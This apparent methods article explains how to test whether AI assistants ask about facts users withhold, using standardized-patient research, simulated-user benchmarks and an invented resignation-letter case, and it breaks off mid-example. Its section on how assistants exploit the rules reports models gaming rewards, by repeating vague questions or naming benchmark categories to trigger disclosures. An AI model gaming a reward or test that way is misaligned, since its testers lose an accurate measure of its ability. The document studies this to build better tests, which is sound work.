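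Patients also seem to do better when doctors use the answer. In the 2013 study, the original problem (such as high blood pressure) improved in 71% of cases where the resident had adapted the plan to the patient's circumstances and 46% of cases where the resident had not. The gap was almost the same in the larger program, 73% against 46%. These comparisons are observational, so part of the gap may be because some circumstances are easier to deal with, or because doctors who adapt their plans are better in other ways.

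### Errors that leave no trace

A contextual error is hard to find afterward. If a doctor never learns that a patient can't afford an inhaler, the medical record shows worsening asthma and a sensible increase in treatment. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues estimated in *Uncharted territory* what the errors in the 399 visits would have cost real patients and their insurers. The total was about $174,000, and a reviewer with only the medical records could have detected $8,745 (5%) of it. The median cost of a wrong plan was $231 in the contextual variant and $30 in the biomedical one.

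The dollar amounts depend heavily on the four cases. One patient was losing weight because he wasn't getting enough to eat, and doctors who missed this typically ordered an expensive search for cancer. When a doctor left out necessary care, the researchers assumed that the patient lost a benefit equal to its price, such as $164 for a month's supply of the cheaper inhaler. For AI testers, the more important finding is that a reviewer could see very little. Someone who reads a polite request and an excellent letter in a chat log has no reason to object unless they know about the visa from another source, such as the script of a test case.

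Feedback on errors can help clinicians improve, though they seem to improve more at some steps than at others. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (2020), Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues sent actors on 217 unannounced visits to 59 primary care providers in New Jersey. Each provider received a report and a coaching call after two visits, then saw two more actors. Providers did 46% of what the checklists called for before the feedback and 56% after it. They identified depression in 52% of the relevant visits before the feedback and 70% after it. When they identified depression, they addressed it 14% of the time before the feedback and 24% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

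This was a before-and-after comparison with no group of providers who had actor visits but no feedback, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Schwartz and Weiner also own a company that offers this kind of testing. The Veterans Affairs program found a smaller change in the last step, where clinicians addressed 67% of revealed circumstances before feedback and 72% afterward.

### What to count in a test of an AI assistant

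Researchers can score the steps separately with good agreement. *Content Coding for Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) describes a method in which a coder who finds a clue first writes down the most direct question a doctor could ask about it. The coder then listens for a question close enough to count, a relevant circumstance, and a plan that addresses that circumstance. Two coders working independently agreed 88% of the time on whether the doctor had asked about the clue, 94% on whether a circumstance had emerged, and 85% on whether the plan addressed it.

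The manual has useful rules for what counts as a probe. A question has to relate to the clue, but it can be clumsy. If a patient's diabetes is out of control, "So, you live alone?" earns no credit if it is asked as small talk. A statement also counts if it shows that the doctor has noticed the clue and gets the patient to explain. The plan has to fit the patient's problem as well. Arranging travel money doesn't fit if the problem is that the patient can't read the numbers on an insulin syringe.

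For an AI assistant, this suggests four separate measures, each with its own denominator:

| Measure | Share of which conversations | In the resignation case |
|---|---|---|
| Clue noticed | Those with a clue | The assistant refers to the user's move |
| Probe made | Those with a clue | It asks whether the right to stay depends on the job |
| Fact disclosed | Those with a hidden fact | The user says that the employer sponsors the visa |
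| Answer changed | Those in which the fact came out | The letter leaves the date open, with advice to check the visa first |

Noticing is the hardest to measure, because an assistant may notice a clue without mentioning it. A comment such as "moving for a job is a big step" shows that it noticed. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before replying, the tester can look there too, but the assistant may have noticed the clue even if it mentions it in neither place. The other three measures depend on what the assistant and the user write.

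Reporting only the quality of the final answer can hide whether an assistant fails to ask about a fact or fails to use it. Suppose users always disclose the fact when asked and never otherwise, and an assistant can write a good letter only if it knows the fact. One assistant asks in 25% of conversations and uses the user's reply in 88% of those. Another asks in 88% and uses the reply in 25% of those. Both write a good letter in 22% of conversations, but training the second assistant to ask more often would help very little.

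A tester should also record whether the fact came out in reply to a probe. Users sometimes volunteer it, as patients in the Veterans Affairs program did 821 times. The assistant then deserves no credit for eliciting the fact, but the tester can still check whether the assistant uses it. The same applies if the assistant asks every user the same ten questions and one happens to uncover the visa. A fixed list of questions may also work poorly, because *Physician Characteristics That Promote or Impede Contextualized Care Planning* reports that doctors who took histories from a checklist were the least likely to probe patients' circumstances.

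## Writing the script: what the user says, and when

An assistant's score depends partly on how readily the scripted user reveals information. If the user with the visa mentions it as soon as the assistant asks "Anything else?", nearly any assistant that asks a question will uncover it, but far fewer will if the user waits for a question about immigration status. The case writer therefore has to decide in advance what the user volunteers and which questions get the user to reveal the rest.

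### The parts of a script

*Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Song, Gong and colleagues, 2024), a study of online doctors in China, used scripts close to what an AI tester needs, because the consultations took place in text. Ten actors consulted 594 doctors about either hives or diarrhea in a child who wasn't present. Each script contained a detailed background story, an opening statement, an illness history in question-and-answer form, lines for insisting on a diagnosis, prescription or advice if the doctor gave none, and a closing. Specialists checked the medical content, and two professors per script worked to make the wording sound like ordinary speech.

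Script writers can easily forget to include lines in which the user insists on an answer. Without them, an AI assistant could keep asking questions until the conversation ends, leaving little to score. If the user says "Could you just write it, please?" after a fixed number of questions, the tester will more often get a letter to mark. Insisting doesn't always work, though. In the Chinese study, only 321 of the 594 consultations counted as effective, meaning that the doctor gave a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral.

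A script with hidden facts also has to separate what the user volunteers from what they hold back. In *Development of a Culturally Sensitive Intervention for Cervical Cancer Screening Promotion*, the actor plays a transgender patient who describes pelvic pain and irregular bleeding without being asked. The patient reports a mastectomy, testosterone use and a family history of cervical cancer only "if prompted". The user's main problem can also differ from their request. In *A teachable moment communication process for smoking cessation talk*, researchers gave each patient a most pressing concern that could differ from the main reason for the visit.

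A complete script for testing an AI assistant would contain:

- a background, with more detail than will come up, so that the user's answers agree with each other
- an opening message, word for word
- one or more clues, in the opening message or in later answers
- the hidden facts, each with the reason the user hasn't mentioned it
- a disclosure rule for each hidden fact
- the user's emotional tone, and what changes it
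- answers to likely questions, and a rule for unforeseen ones
- lines for insisting and for ending the conversation

A clue should suggest the fact without giving it away. *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* used the same scripts for human actors and a language model, and the actors trained until they could play their parts consistently "without prompting or leading statements". "I moved here for this job" meets that standard, but "I hope leaving won't cause trouble with my papers" is too leading, because the user practically raises the question the assistant is supposed to think of.

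The script needs separate instructions for emotion because emotion affects how much a person says. *Developing standardized patient-based cases for communication training* recommends a written profile of each emotional state, with directions for when the actor should amplify or dampen it. It also recommends closing comments for encounters in which the examinee misses the emotion entirely. In a text chat, a simulated user can show emotion only through words, punctuation and the length of its replies, so the script should describe these.

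Song and colleagues tried to prepare an answer to every question a doctor might ask. That may be possible for hives, but an AI assistant helping with a letter could ask about almost anything. A workable rule for unscripted questions is that the simulated user may invent details that can't affect the right answer, and otherwise says "I don't know". A simulated user who improvises "my wife's insurance covers me" changes the case, and the tester may not notice.

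If a language model plays the user, the script becomes its prompt. In *Empowering Educators to Build AI Chatbots in Health Professions Education*, Goh, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise teachers to specify the simulated patient's role, knowledge, conversational style and tone, and what it must not do. They warn that beginners often create a patient who tells the student everything. To prevent this, they recommend instructing the model to answer only the question asked and to reveal details gradually. A tester also needs to specify what the assistant must ask to learn each fact, because "gradually" leaves the timing up to the model.

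### How hard each fact should be to get

Case writers can choose among four grades of release. The examples come from the full case at the end of this section, in which a user called Dana asks for a resignation letter.

| Grade | What releases the fact | The user this suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | Nothing; the user says it unasked | Sees that it matters and is happy to say it | The letter should take effect today |
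| Open question | A general invitation to say more | Knows it matters but hasn't had a reason to bring it up | Her manager has threatened to dismiss her |
| Specific question | A question about that topic | Doesn't see what it has to do with the request | She is having surgery in six weeks |
| Trust | A question about the topic, once the assistant has explained why it asks or shown that it won't judge | Fears being judged | Her absences were for medical reasons |

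The writer should choose the grade based on why the user is silent, not on how difficult the test should be. Someone who hasn't realized that resigning could affect their visa will answer a direct question about the visa immediately, but won't mention it unprompted, however warm the assistant is. Someone who is ashamed may dodge a direct question but answer a gentler one. If the script makes both users equally guarded, an assistant that has learned to be gentle will do well on cases where real users would have needed a direct question.

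### What to do if the examinee never asks

In a general-practice examination in Flanders, the actor eventually reveals the hidden concern whether or not the trainee asks. Schoenmakers and Wens (2014), in *The objective structured clinical examination revisited for postgraduate trainees in general practice*, tested 340 trainees in an OSCE with eight 12-minute stations. Average scores on the older examination had risen as high as 75%, and the universities suspected it had become too simple for doctors at this stage, so they gave each simulated patient two related reasons for coming.

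In one case, a school doctor has referred a father to a general practitioner because his six-year-old son is overweight. The father mentions the referral at once. He also believes, wrongly, that the boy's flat feet need treatment before he can take part in sports. He brings this up if the trainee asks whether he has any other concerns. If the trainee hasn't asked after a certain time, the father raises it anyway, and the trainee loses the checklist credit for eliciting this second reason for the visit.

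Without this fallback, a trainee who forgot one question would lose every mark for dealing with the answer. Schoenmakers and Wens thought failing the station that way would be undeserved. With the fallback, an examiner can see that a trainee doesn't ask about other concerns but is good at correcting a parent's mistaken belief. The study doesn't report how many trainees had to be told, so it doesn't show how often doctors miss a second concern.

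AI testers have another reason to use a fallback. If an assistant asks about the visa in only 5 of 100 conversations, the tester can see whether it uses the information in only those five. If the user eventually mentions the visa in the other 95, the tester can check all 100. The two groups need separate scores, because an assistant may respond differently to a fact it asked for than to one the user volunteers.

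A chat has no natural time limit, and an assistant may deliver the finished letter in its first reply. The fallback should probably come right after that. The tester saves the letter for scoring, and the user then mentions the visa while thanking the assistant. A good second letter shouldn't cancel the fault in the first, because a real user might already have sent the first one.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

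Open questions are useful because people often have more to raise than they first mention. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit but often mention only one when asked "What can I do for you today?" A doctor can follow up with a general question, but in one experiment its effect depended on a single word.

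Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, studied 20 American family doctors and 224 patients, who listed their concerns before the visit. After each doctor had seen four patients as usual, the researchers randomly assigned the doctor to ask the rest either "Is there *anything* else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something". Compared with the usual visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, those that patients had listed but the visit never dealt with. The "anything" question had no detectable effect on unmet concerns. Neither question made visits longer.

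Showing that the two questions differ takes a direct comparison, because a clear effect for one and an unclear effect for the other doesn't prove it. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the study. The proposed explanation is that people tend to use "any" in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones, so "anything else?" encourages patients to say no.

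A British study did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues recruited 320 patients of 21 general practitioners. Some of the GPs asked "Are there *any* other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" and others asked the same question with "some" instead of "any". The word made no apparent difference to the number of concerns patients raised. However, the study was designed to test whether a larger trial was feasible, and there was little room for improvement, since only nine of 252 patients left without voicing everything they had planned to. In about half of the visits without a scripted question, patients brought up further issues unasked. The phrasing may also have weakened the effect of "some", because "Are there some other concerns" is less natural English than "Is there something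 else".

These patients seem far more forthcoming than those in the study by Barry and colleagues, most of whom left something unsaid. Perhaps people will report a sore knee on a questionnaire but not a fear of cancer.

The conflicting results give case writers good reason not to let a score depend on "any" or "some". The disclosure rule should treat the two wordings alike, and the script should list several examples of what counts as an open question. Both studies measured concerns that patients already meant to raise, so they provide little evidence about a fact whose importance the user hasn't recognized, like the visa.

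### Releasing a fact when the question matches

VagueBench, the benchmark that removes details from real requests, has one of the clearest sets of disclosure rules. In one of its cases, the user writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The full request is for restaurant recommendations near University Avenue, suitable for a business dinner, at around $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The simulated user's prompt contains a table with each missing item, the topics that trigger it and the reply to give. Zhang and colleagues have the user handle each question as follows:

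1. A language model judges whether the question has the same meaning as one of the triggers. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" matches the budget, even if it doesn't repeat the listed words.
2. If the question matches one item, the user reveals that item and nothing more. If it matches several, the user reveals all of them in one reply.
3. If nothing matches, the user deflects with a stock phrase such as "you decide for me" or "I haven't decided yet".
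4. The user never volunteers an item. Once the user has revealed it, asking again earns no credit and gets the same answer or "I mentioned that earlier".

The rules make the results easy to check because a tester can match any reply to a row in the table and see why the user revealed the budget. A low randomness setting also helps the user respond similarly to similar questions.

However, the simulated user sometimes answers less naturally than a real one. If the assistant asks "any requirements for your meal?", the user mentions only the business dinner, because that is the closest match to the question. A real diner would probably mention the budget and the private room too. But Zhang and colleagues note that their user is more cooperative than real people, who may answer partially, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

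The stock deflections also work better for questions about restaurant preferences than for questions about hidden facts. "No particular preference" is a harmless answer to a question about dessert. In a visa case, a user who answers "Is there anything that could make leaving complicated?" with "no, nothing" has said something false, and an assistant that then stops asking has behaved reasonably. Deflections for hidden facts should be neutral and true from the user's point of view, such as "Not that I can think of" from someone who can't think of anything.

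VagueBench also has only one level of disclosure, so a rude question about the budget gets the same answer as a tactful one. That is fine for a budget, but it can't test whether an assistant can make an ashamed person comfortable enough to talk.

### Releasing a fact when enough evidence has built up

MedConceal's simulated patients keep their concerns back until the doctor has shown enough skill. Han and colleagues have software keep a running number for each hidden concern, which they call evidence. After every message from the doctor, it goes through these steps:

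1. A language model scores the message from 0 to 1 on ten signals. They include inviting the patient to talk about worries, leaving room for an answer and responding to emotion.
2. The software measures how many words the message shares with the description of each hidden concern.
3. A formula combines these scores into a probability, *p*, that this message would get the patient to reveal that concern.
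4. The software mixes *p* with the evidence from earlier messages.
5. The patient reveals the concern if the evidence reaches a high threshold once, or stays above a lower one for several messages in a row.

The fourth step uses

$$E_{t+1} = \alpha E_t + (1-\alpha)\,p_t$$

where *E* is the evidence and *α* is the weight on what the doctor did before. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the evidence starts at 0 and the high threshold is 0.65, and leave the lower threshold aside. The doctor asks three questions that each score 0.8. After the first, the evidence is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. After the second it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and after the third it is 0.7, so the patient reveals the concern. The last column of the table shows what happens if the third message is a brusque remark that scores 0.

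| Message | Evidence if every message scores 0.8 | Evidence if the third scores 0 and the rest 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 (revealed) | 0.30 |
| 4 | | 0.55 |
| 5 | | 0.675 (revealed) |

One brusque remark makes the doctor need two extra messages, which seems fairly realistic. The formula also sets a minimum message quality. After *n* messages with the same score *p*, the evidence is *p*(1 − *α*ⁿ), which never exceeds *p*, so a doctor whose questions all score 0.6 would never reach 0.65, however long the conversation. The lower threshold gives such a doctor another way to succeed.

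The patients in the actual benchmark reveal information more readily than this example suggests. Han and colleagues give earlier evidence a weight of 0.65 and set the reveal threshold at 0.20. A single question that scores 0.8 then produces evidence of 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is above the threshold. Three messages that score only 0.3 would produce about 0.22, which is also above it.

Small changes to these settings greatly affect the results. Han and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 and ran the conversations again. The share of concerns that patients revealed to Doctor-R1, a model trained to question patients, fell from 35% to 16%. Doctor-R1 was better than Qwen-3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, at identifying the right kinds of concern under all four settings they tried, but its lead shrank from 45 points to between 5 and 10. It is therefore safer to compare assistants under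 the same settings than to rely heavily on any single percentage.

Gradual release suits embarrassing facts, and the ten signals draw on established ways of coding conversations between doctors and patients. But Han and colleagues fitted the formula to labels produced by an automated process, not to records of when real patients disclosed information, so the pace of disclosure is an educated guess. Developers may also find it hard to understand why a simulated patient stayed silent, because that depends on eleven numbers and their weights.

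A written version of the trust grade would be easier to use in most cases. The script could require the assistant to ask about the absences and either explain why it is asking or acknowledge what the user has already said. A tester can check both conditions by reading the conversation, although this rule would miss some of the finer differences that MedConceal is meant to capture.

### How assistants exploit the rules

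Any fixed rule creates an opportunity for shortcuts, especially if developers also use the simulated user for training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded it according to how much the customer's answer helped it predict what the customer wanted:

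$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

*G* is a written description of the customer's true goal, *L* is its length in tokens (short pieces of text), *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The model assigns a probability to the description with and without the question and answer, and the reward is the improvement per token. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and settle the difference with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the exchange gets a reward of −0.05, because the answer adds nothing. Asking how the customer wants to pay gets 0.65, because the answer includes the gift card's number.

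This reward depends on how much the customer says, regardless of why. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulated customer that revealed the next part of the hidden goal when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model soon learned to repeat vague questions like this one, and it earned high rewards without learning to work out what was missing.

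Deng and colleagues responded by training with a stricter customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the assistant to be more specific. They still tested with the original, more generous customer, so the test could still reward vague questions. The trained model doesn't appear to have relied much on vague questions, since it asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training.

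But a real person might well answer a vague question. In the experiment by Heritage and colleagues, over half of the patients with more than one concern said yes even to "anything else". A simulated user who always replies "No, that's all" penalizes an assistant for asking a question that would help many people and takes a few seconds to answer. An assistant trained on such users could learn never to ask it.

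The objection is right about facts that the user knows are relevant. An open question should release those facts, but only the first time, so that the assistant gains nothing by repeating it. The objection is mostly wrong about facts whose relevance the user doesn't see, because an honest person would then answer, "No, that's all." Grading each fact by why the user holds it back therefore removes most of the conflict. A tester can also run half of the conversations with a strict user and half with a generous one. An assistant that does well only with the generous user is probably depending on vague questions.

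An assistant can also ask about everything at once. One message that lists visas, health, debts, family and legal disputes could match every row of a VagueBench table, so the user would reveal all the facts in one reply. People in a hurry tend not to work through such lists. A script can have the user answer only the first two questions in any message, which rewards an assistant for putting the important one first.

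In MedConceal, a doctor could use the benchmark's own category names to ask whether the patient has any "misconceptions" or "financial concerns". Han and colleagues block the evidence from rising after such a message. In one version of the test, Qwen-3.5-9B used the category names this way in 42% of its messages. The block has to be narrow because "Are you worried about the cost?" is a good question that touches on the same category as "financial concerns".

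### A full case: the letter that takes effect today

The case below is set in the United States, where many people get health insurance through their employer. Its details are invented.

Dana Reyes is 38 and has worked full-time for four years in the billing department of a furniture company with 200 employees. She has missed eleven days since the spring because of a slipped disc, and last week her manager told her she would lose her job if she missed another. She is having back surgery in six weeks, and the company's insurance will pay for most of it. Dana feels humiliated and wants to quit before she can be fired. The insurer has sent her a letter approving the operation, so she assumes the coverage is settled.

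Her opening message is: "Can you write me a resignation letter, effective today? I want to hand it in before they do it for me. Short and polite, please. I'm Dana Reyes, billing coordinator at Harlow Furniture." The request contains everything the assistant needs to write the letter. The clue is "before they do it for me". If the medical reason for her absences comes out, that becomes a clue to the surgery.

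| Hidden fact | Why Dana hasn't mentioned it | What releases it | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager has threatened to dismiss her | She wants a letter and sees no need to tell the story | A question about her remark, or the first open question | "My manager says one more day off and I'm out." |
| Her absences were medical | She is afraid it will sound like an excuse | A question about the days off, if the assistant explains why it asks or has acknowledged the threat kindly | "It's my back. I've got a slipped disc." |
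| She is having surgery in six weeks | She doesn't see what it has to do with the letter | A question about treatment, her health in the coming months or what she might lose by leaving today | "I'm having an operation in six weeks." |
| The surgery depends on the job's insurance | She thinks the approval is final | A question about insurance or how she will pay for treatment | "It's through work. They've already approved it." |

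If the assistant asks about health insurance, Dana reveals the last two facts, because she would think of the operation first. An assistant can therefore find out what matters most without learning about the absences. If it asks abruptly about the days off, she says, "I'd rather not go into it," but she will still answer if it then explains why the reason for them could matter. If it asks a second open question, she says, "No, just the letter."

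Dana is tired and in a hurry. She writes one or two short sentences at a time and answers no more than two questions per message. If the assistant lectures her about leaving without notice, her replies become shorter. If it acknowledges that the threat must have been upsetting, they become a little longer, but she still follows the table. She doesn't know what her contract or the law says. She may invent trivial details, such as her favorite lunch, but nothing about her health, money, family or other jobs.

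If the assistant sends three messages in a row that contain only questions, Dana says, "Can you just write it, please?" If the assistant delivers a letter before the surgery has come up, the tester saves the letter for scoring and Dana replies: "Thanks. At least I can rest before my operation. It's in six weeks and the company insurance has approved it, so that's one less worry." The assistant gets one more reply, and then the conversation ends.

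An assistant that knows all this should advise Dana not to hand in the letter today. Her coverage might end on her last day or at the end of the month, and the insurer may not pay for an operation after that, even though it was approved. She could probably stay on the company's plan for a while, but she might have to pay the full premium herself. She may also have a right to unpaid medical leave that keeps her insurance in place, and dismissing her for these absences might be illegal. The assistant should suggest that she speak to the insurer and an employment lawyer first, and it can offer an undated letter in the meantime. If Dana hears this and still wants to resign today, the assistant should write the letter she asked for.

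A lawyer should check the case before anyone uses it, as dermatologists checked the script about hives. The right to medical leave depends partly on the size of the company and how long the person has worked there, so the background includes both. An error in the script would lead a tester to mark good answers wrong.

The control version begins with the same message, but Dana is hiding nothing important. She starts a new job on Monday, and her manager has agreed that today is her last day. He has been joking that he'll write her resignation letter himself if she doesn't get around to it, which is what she means by "before they do it for me." She is healthy and has insurance through her wife. If the assistant asks about the remark, she says, "My boss keeps threatening to write it for me. Today's my last day, it's all agreed." If it asks about insurance, she says, "I'm on my wife's plan."

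The right response here is a short, polite letter that takes effect today. Testers shouldn't mark the assistant down for asking one question about the remark, because the opening message doesn't show which version of Dana is writing. They should mark it down if it urges her to wait or explains medical leave after she answers. To follow the four-variant design used with doctors, a tester would add one version with the threat but no surgery and one with the surgery but no threat.

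## Whether the simulated user keeps to the script

Dana is supposed to keep quiet about her operation until the assistant asks a relevant question or delivers the letter. If the language model playing her brings it up sooner, the conversation can't show whether the assistant would have asked.

Medical examiners measure this kind of fault with portrayal accuracy, the share of a case's essential features that the person playing the patient presents correctly. Vu and Barrows count features of the history, the physical examination and the patient's emotions. In a case with hidden facts, when the patient reveals them should count too, so Dana's silence about the operation is as essential a feature as the operation itself.

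Accuracy is different from realism. Dana could release every fact at the right moment in sentences nobody would type, or chat convincingly about a mortgage and a sick father that aren't in the script. A natural-sounding conversation is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and it doesn't prove realism either. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score and found that their individual answers differed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users can follow a script and still be more cooperative than real ones.

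### What trained actors achieve

Vu and Barrows report that carefully trained actors with experienced trainers had average accuracy between 90.2% and 93.4%, or one or two mistakes per encounter in a case with 20 essential features. Actors also stayed accurate over a one-day examination. Small mistakes could change students' scores on a single case, or whether they passed it, but had little effect on average scores or failure rates for the whole examination.

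The mistakes of different actors on different cases presumably partly cancel out. This may not happen in a test of an AI assistant, because one model usually plays every user. If that model tends to reveal too much, it will do so across cases, and running each case a hundred times won't remove the error.

More recently, Emerson, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Patients with LLMs*, had two experts label 2,248 individual answers that actors gave to medical students in four cases. The experts' percentages differ partly because they coded only some of the same transcripts.

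| Label | Example | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers both parts of a question and adds nothing | 72% | 65% |
| Too much | Asked whether she feels she is dying when short of breath, says no but adds that her chest pounds | 3% | 1% |
| Too little | Mentions stress headaches but leaves out that they feel like a band around the head | 2% | Under 1% |
| Incorrect | Describes her periods as heavy throughout, when only the first three days are | 2% | 3% |
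| Not applicable | Replies to a thank-you | 21% | 32% |

Excluding the last row, the actors answered correctly 91% of the time by the first expert's count and 94% by the second's. These figures are close to the older ones, although they measure answers instead of features.

These actors trained individually and in groups. At least three learned each case, and they watched and corrected one another. Every encounter began with the same opening statement. For open questions, the actors had acceptable answers to give in a fixed order, so that they wouldn't reveal too much at once. They denied any symptom that wasn't in the script and gave students no hints.

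No script covers everything, though. For *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, Davies, Crawford and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 23 simulated patients in Adelaide. One described the job as "stick to the script so it's standard, but tailor it" to the situation. Inventing a name for the patient's dog is harmless, but other improvised details can mislead a student or use up the eight minutes allotted.

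Kindness can also lead an actor off the script. When an embarrassed student asked a 75-year-old actor about still having periods, the actor joked about not being able to think back that far. This is a good way to relax a student in class, but in an examination it gives one candidate help that others don't get. Some mistakes start with the script. An actor who read that the patient had "some anorexia" thought this meant an eating disorder, when the writer meant a poor appetite.

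### How language models go wrong

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured oversharing in 375 business tasks. When they changed only the model that played the user, the average task score shifted by 15.2 points. Even in conversations where the AI agent succeeded, the simulated user broke its private instructions 24.4% of the time. The most common breach was giving a fact before the agent had asked for it.

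When the simulated user disclosed information early, the agent's task score changed little, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call (an action such as looking up a record). A tester who only wants to know whether the agent can finish the task might accept that. But early disclosure undermines a test of elicitation, because the user volunteers what the assistant is supposed to draw out.

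Models also invent facts. In *PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025), eight models played emergency patients based on hospital records. Between 2% and 6% of statements about facts in the patient's profile contradicted it, and 32% to 49% of statements added something the profile didn't contain. The researchers allowed these additions so that doctors could ask about anything, and clinicians rated those of the best open model 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. Plausible additions make the simulated patient better for practice, but they are the hardest errors to notice in a test with hidden facts.

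A simulated patient can spoil a test by inventing a detail, even if the detail contradicts nothing in the script. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), the simulated patients kept to their profiles in 18 of 20 checks. In one of the two exceptions, a patient mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although the profile listed no alcohol use. In the other, the profile didn't cover past psychotherapy, and the patient described it in one interview but denied it in two others, so the interviewers were not all meeting the same patient.

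Models can also exaggerate what is in the script. Clinicians in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) rated simulated patients' symptoms as slightly more severe than specified, possibly because the model described them too vividly. A simulated user could similarly make a faint clue obvious.

The simulated user's prompt usually contains the whole script, so the model may also leak its instructions. Dana might write, "I haven't realized that my insurance is at risk," repeating a case writer's note that she could not think herself. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) makes it a design goal that simulated patients never present clinician-only knowledge as their own. Long conversations also risk drift, where the user's later answers stop matching earlier ones. Kyung and colleagues found that smaller models were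 more likely to contradict themselves, and suggest that these models handle long texts less well.

### Actors and models compared

In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 58 cases, with their printed dialogues, from two training books for standardized patients. They asked each model the doctors' questions in the original order and scored the answers on eight criteria. Two of these directly concern keeping to a script. Case consistency means the answers don't contradict the case or add unsupported facts, and controlled disclosure means they don't give facts the doctor didn't ask for.

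| Player | Case consistency (of 100) | Controlled disclosure (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human actors | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| EasyMED | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 84.3 |

EasyMED, the researchers' own system, sorts each question into one of 31 topics, looks up the matching fact and only then words the reply. Separating the choice of fact from the wording seems a good idea for hidden facts. A tester could go further by withholding each fact from the model that writes the replies until the model is allowed to reveal it.

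The near tie with human actors is less impressive than it looks. The human scores come from training books, which presumably print good performances, so they don't show how actors do in ordinary examinations. The questions were also fixed in advance, so nobody followed up when a model said something odd. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that asking Gemini to reason step by step made it explain too much and lowered its disclosure score, but their table shows that score rising slightly, from 96.0 to 96.6.

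A measure can also reward the wrong behavior. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with medical students who played patients in 240 practice examinations. One measure, "information recall", was the share of facts on the patient's sheet that the patient mentioned. The models scored 47% to 52% and the students 44%, but a patient who recited the whole sheet unprompted would score 100%. A more useful result is that one model's patient mentioned 18% of the facts, down from 52%, when the simulated doctor covered only a quarter of the expected points. Recall should fall in this way if disclosure depends on the questions.

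Bonzi and colleagues also had a second model compare each reply with the patient's sheet before the doctor saw it, and send back replies that contradicted the sheet. It sent back replies in 3.6% of the patient's turns. The same arrangement could stop leaks, but only if the checking model has the disclosure rules as well as the facts, because a fact that Dana reveals too early still agrees with her background.

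### An audit of 667 answers per assistant

In October 2026, M R and colleagues published an audit of the simulated user they had used to train and test assistants that ask questions before generating an image. The simulated user has a full description of the picture, but its opening request leaves out 1 to 15 of the details. Under strict rules in its prompt, it should answer only what the assistant asked, choose the most relevant point if a question covers several, and reply to open-ended questions with "Ask me about one specific thing."

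The audit covered 667 answers for each of two trained assistants. One had practiced with a patient user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user who could stop answering. Both faced the patient user in the audit.

| | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in one answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that gave at least two | 31% | 20% |
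| Of the details given, share the assistant had asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Share it had asked for only by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Share the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |

M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants largely obtained details by asking for them and did not simply exploit the simulated user, and the low figures for volunteering support this. The simulated user was much worse at giving one detail at a time. Sometimes it is hard to give only one. For example, one picture contains a road sign with a horse and buggy facing right, and anyone describing the sign might well mention both the buggy and its direction. But most details came out in reply to questions that named only a topic, so a broad question could bring out several at once.

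The average of 1.06 details per answer also overstates how much new information the user gave. Over 667 answers, that is about 707 details, but the test cases contained only 667 hidden details in total, so some answers must have repeated details from earlier ones.

The audit left out the untrained assistant, so it can't show whether training led the others to ask broader questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both played the user and judged the answers, so the judging may have missed patterns typical of that model. Human coders, or at least a model from another developer, would make the check more independent.

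### How a slip changes a score

Suppose two assistants are equally good at questioning Dana, and each asks about her insurance in 30 of 100 conversations. The tester counts how often Dana reveals that her company's plan is paying for the operation. Both assistants should score 30%.

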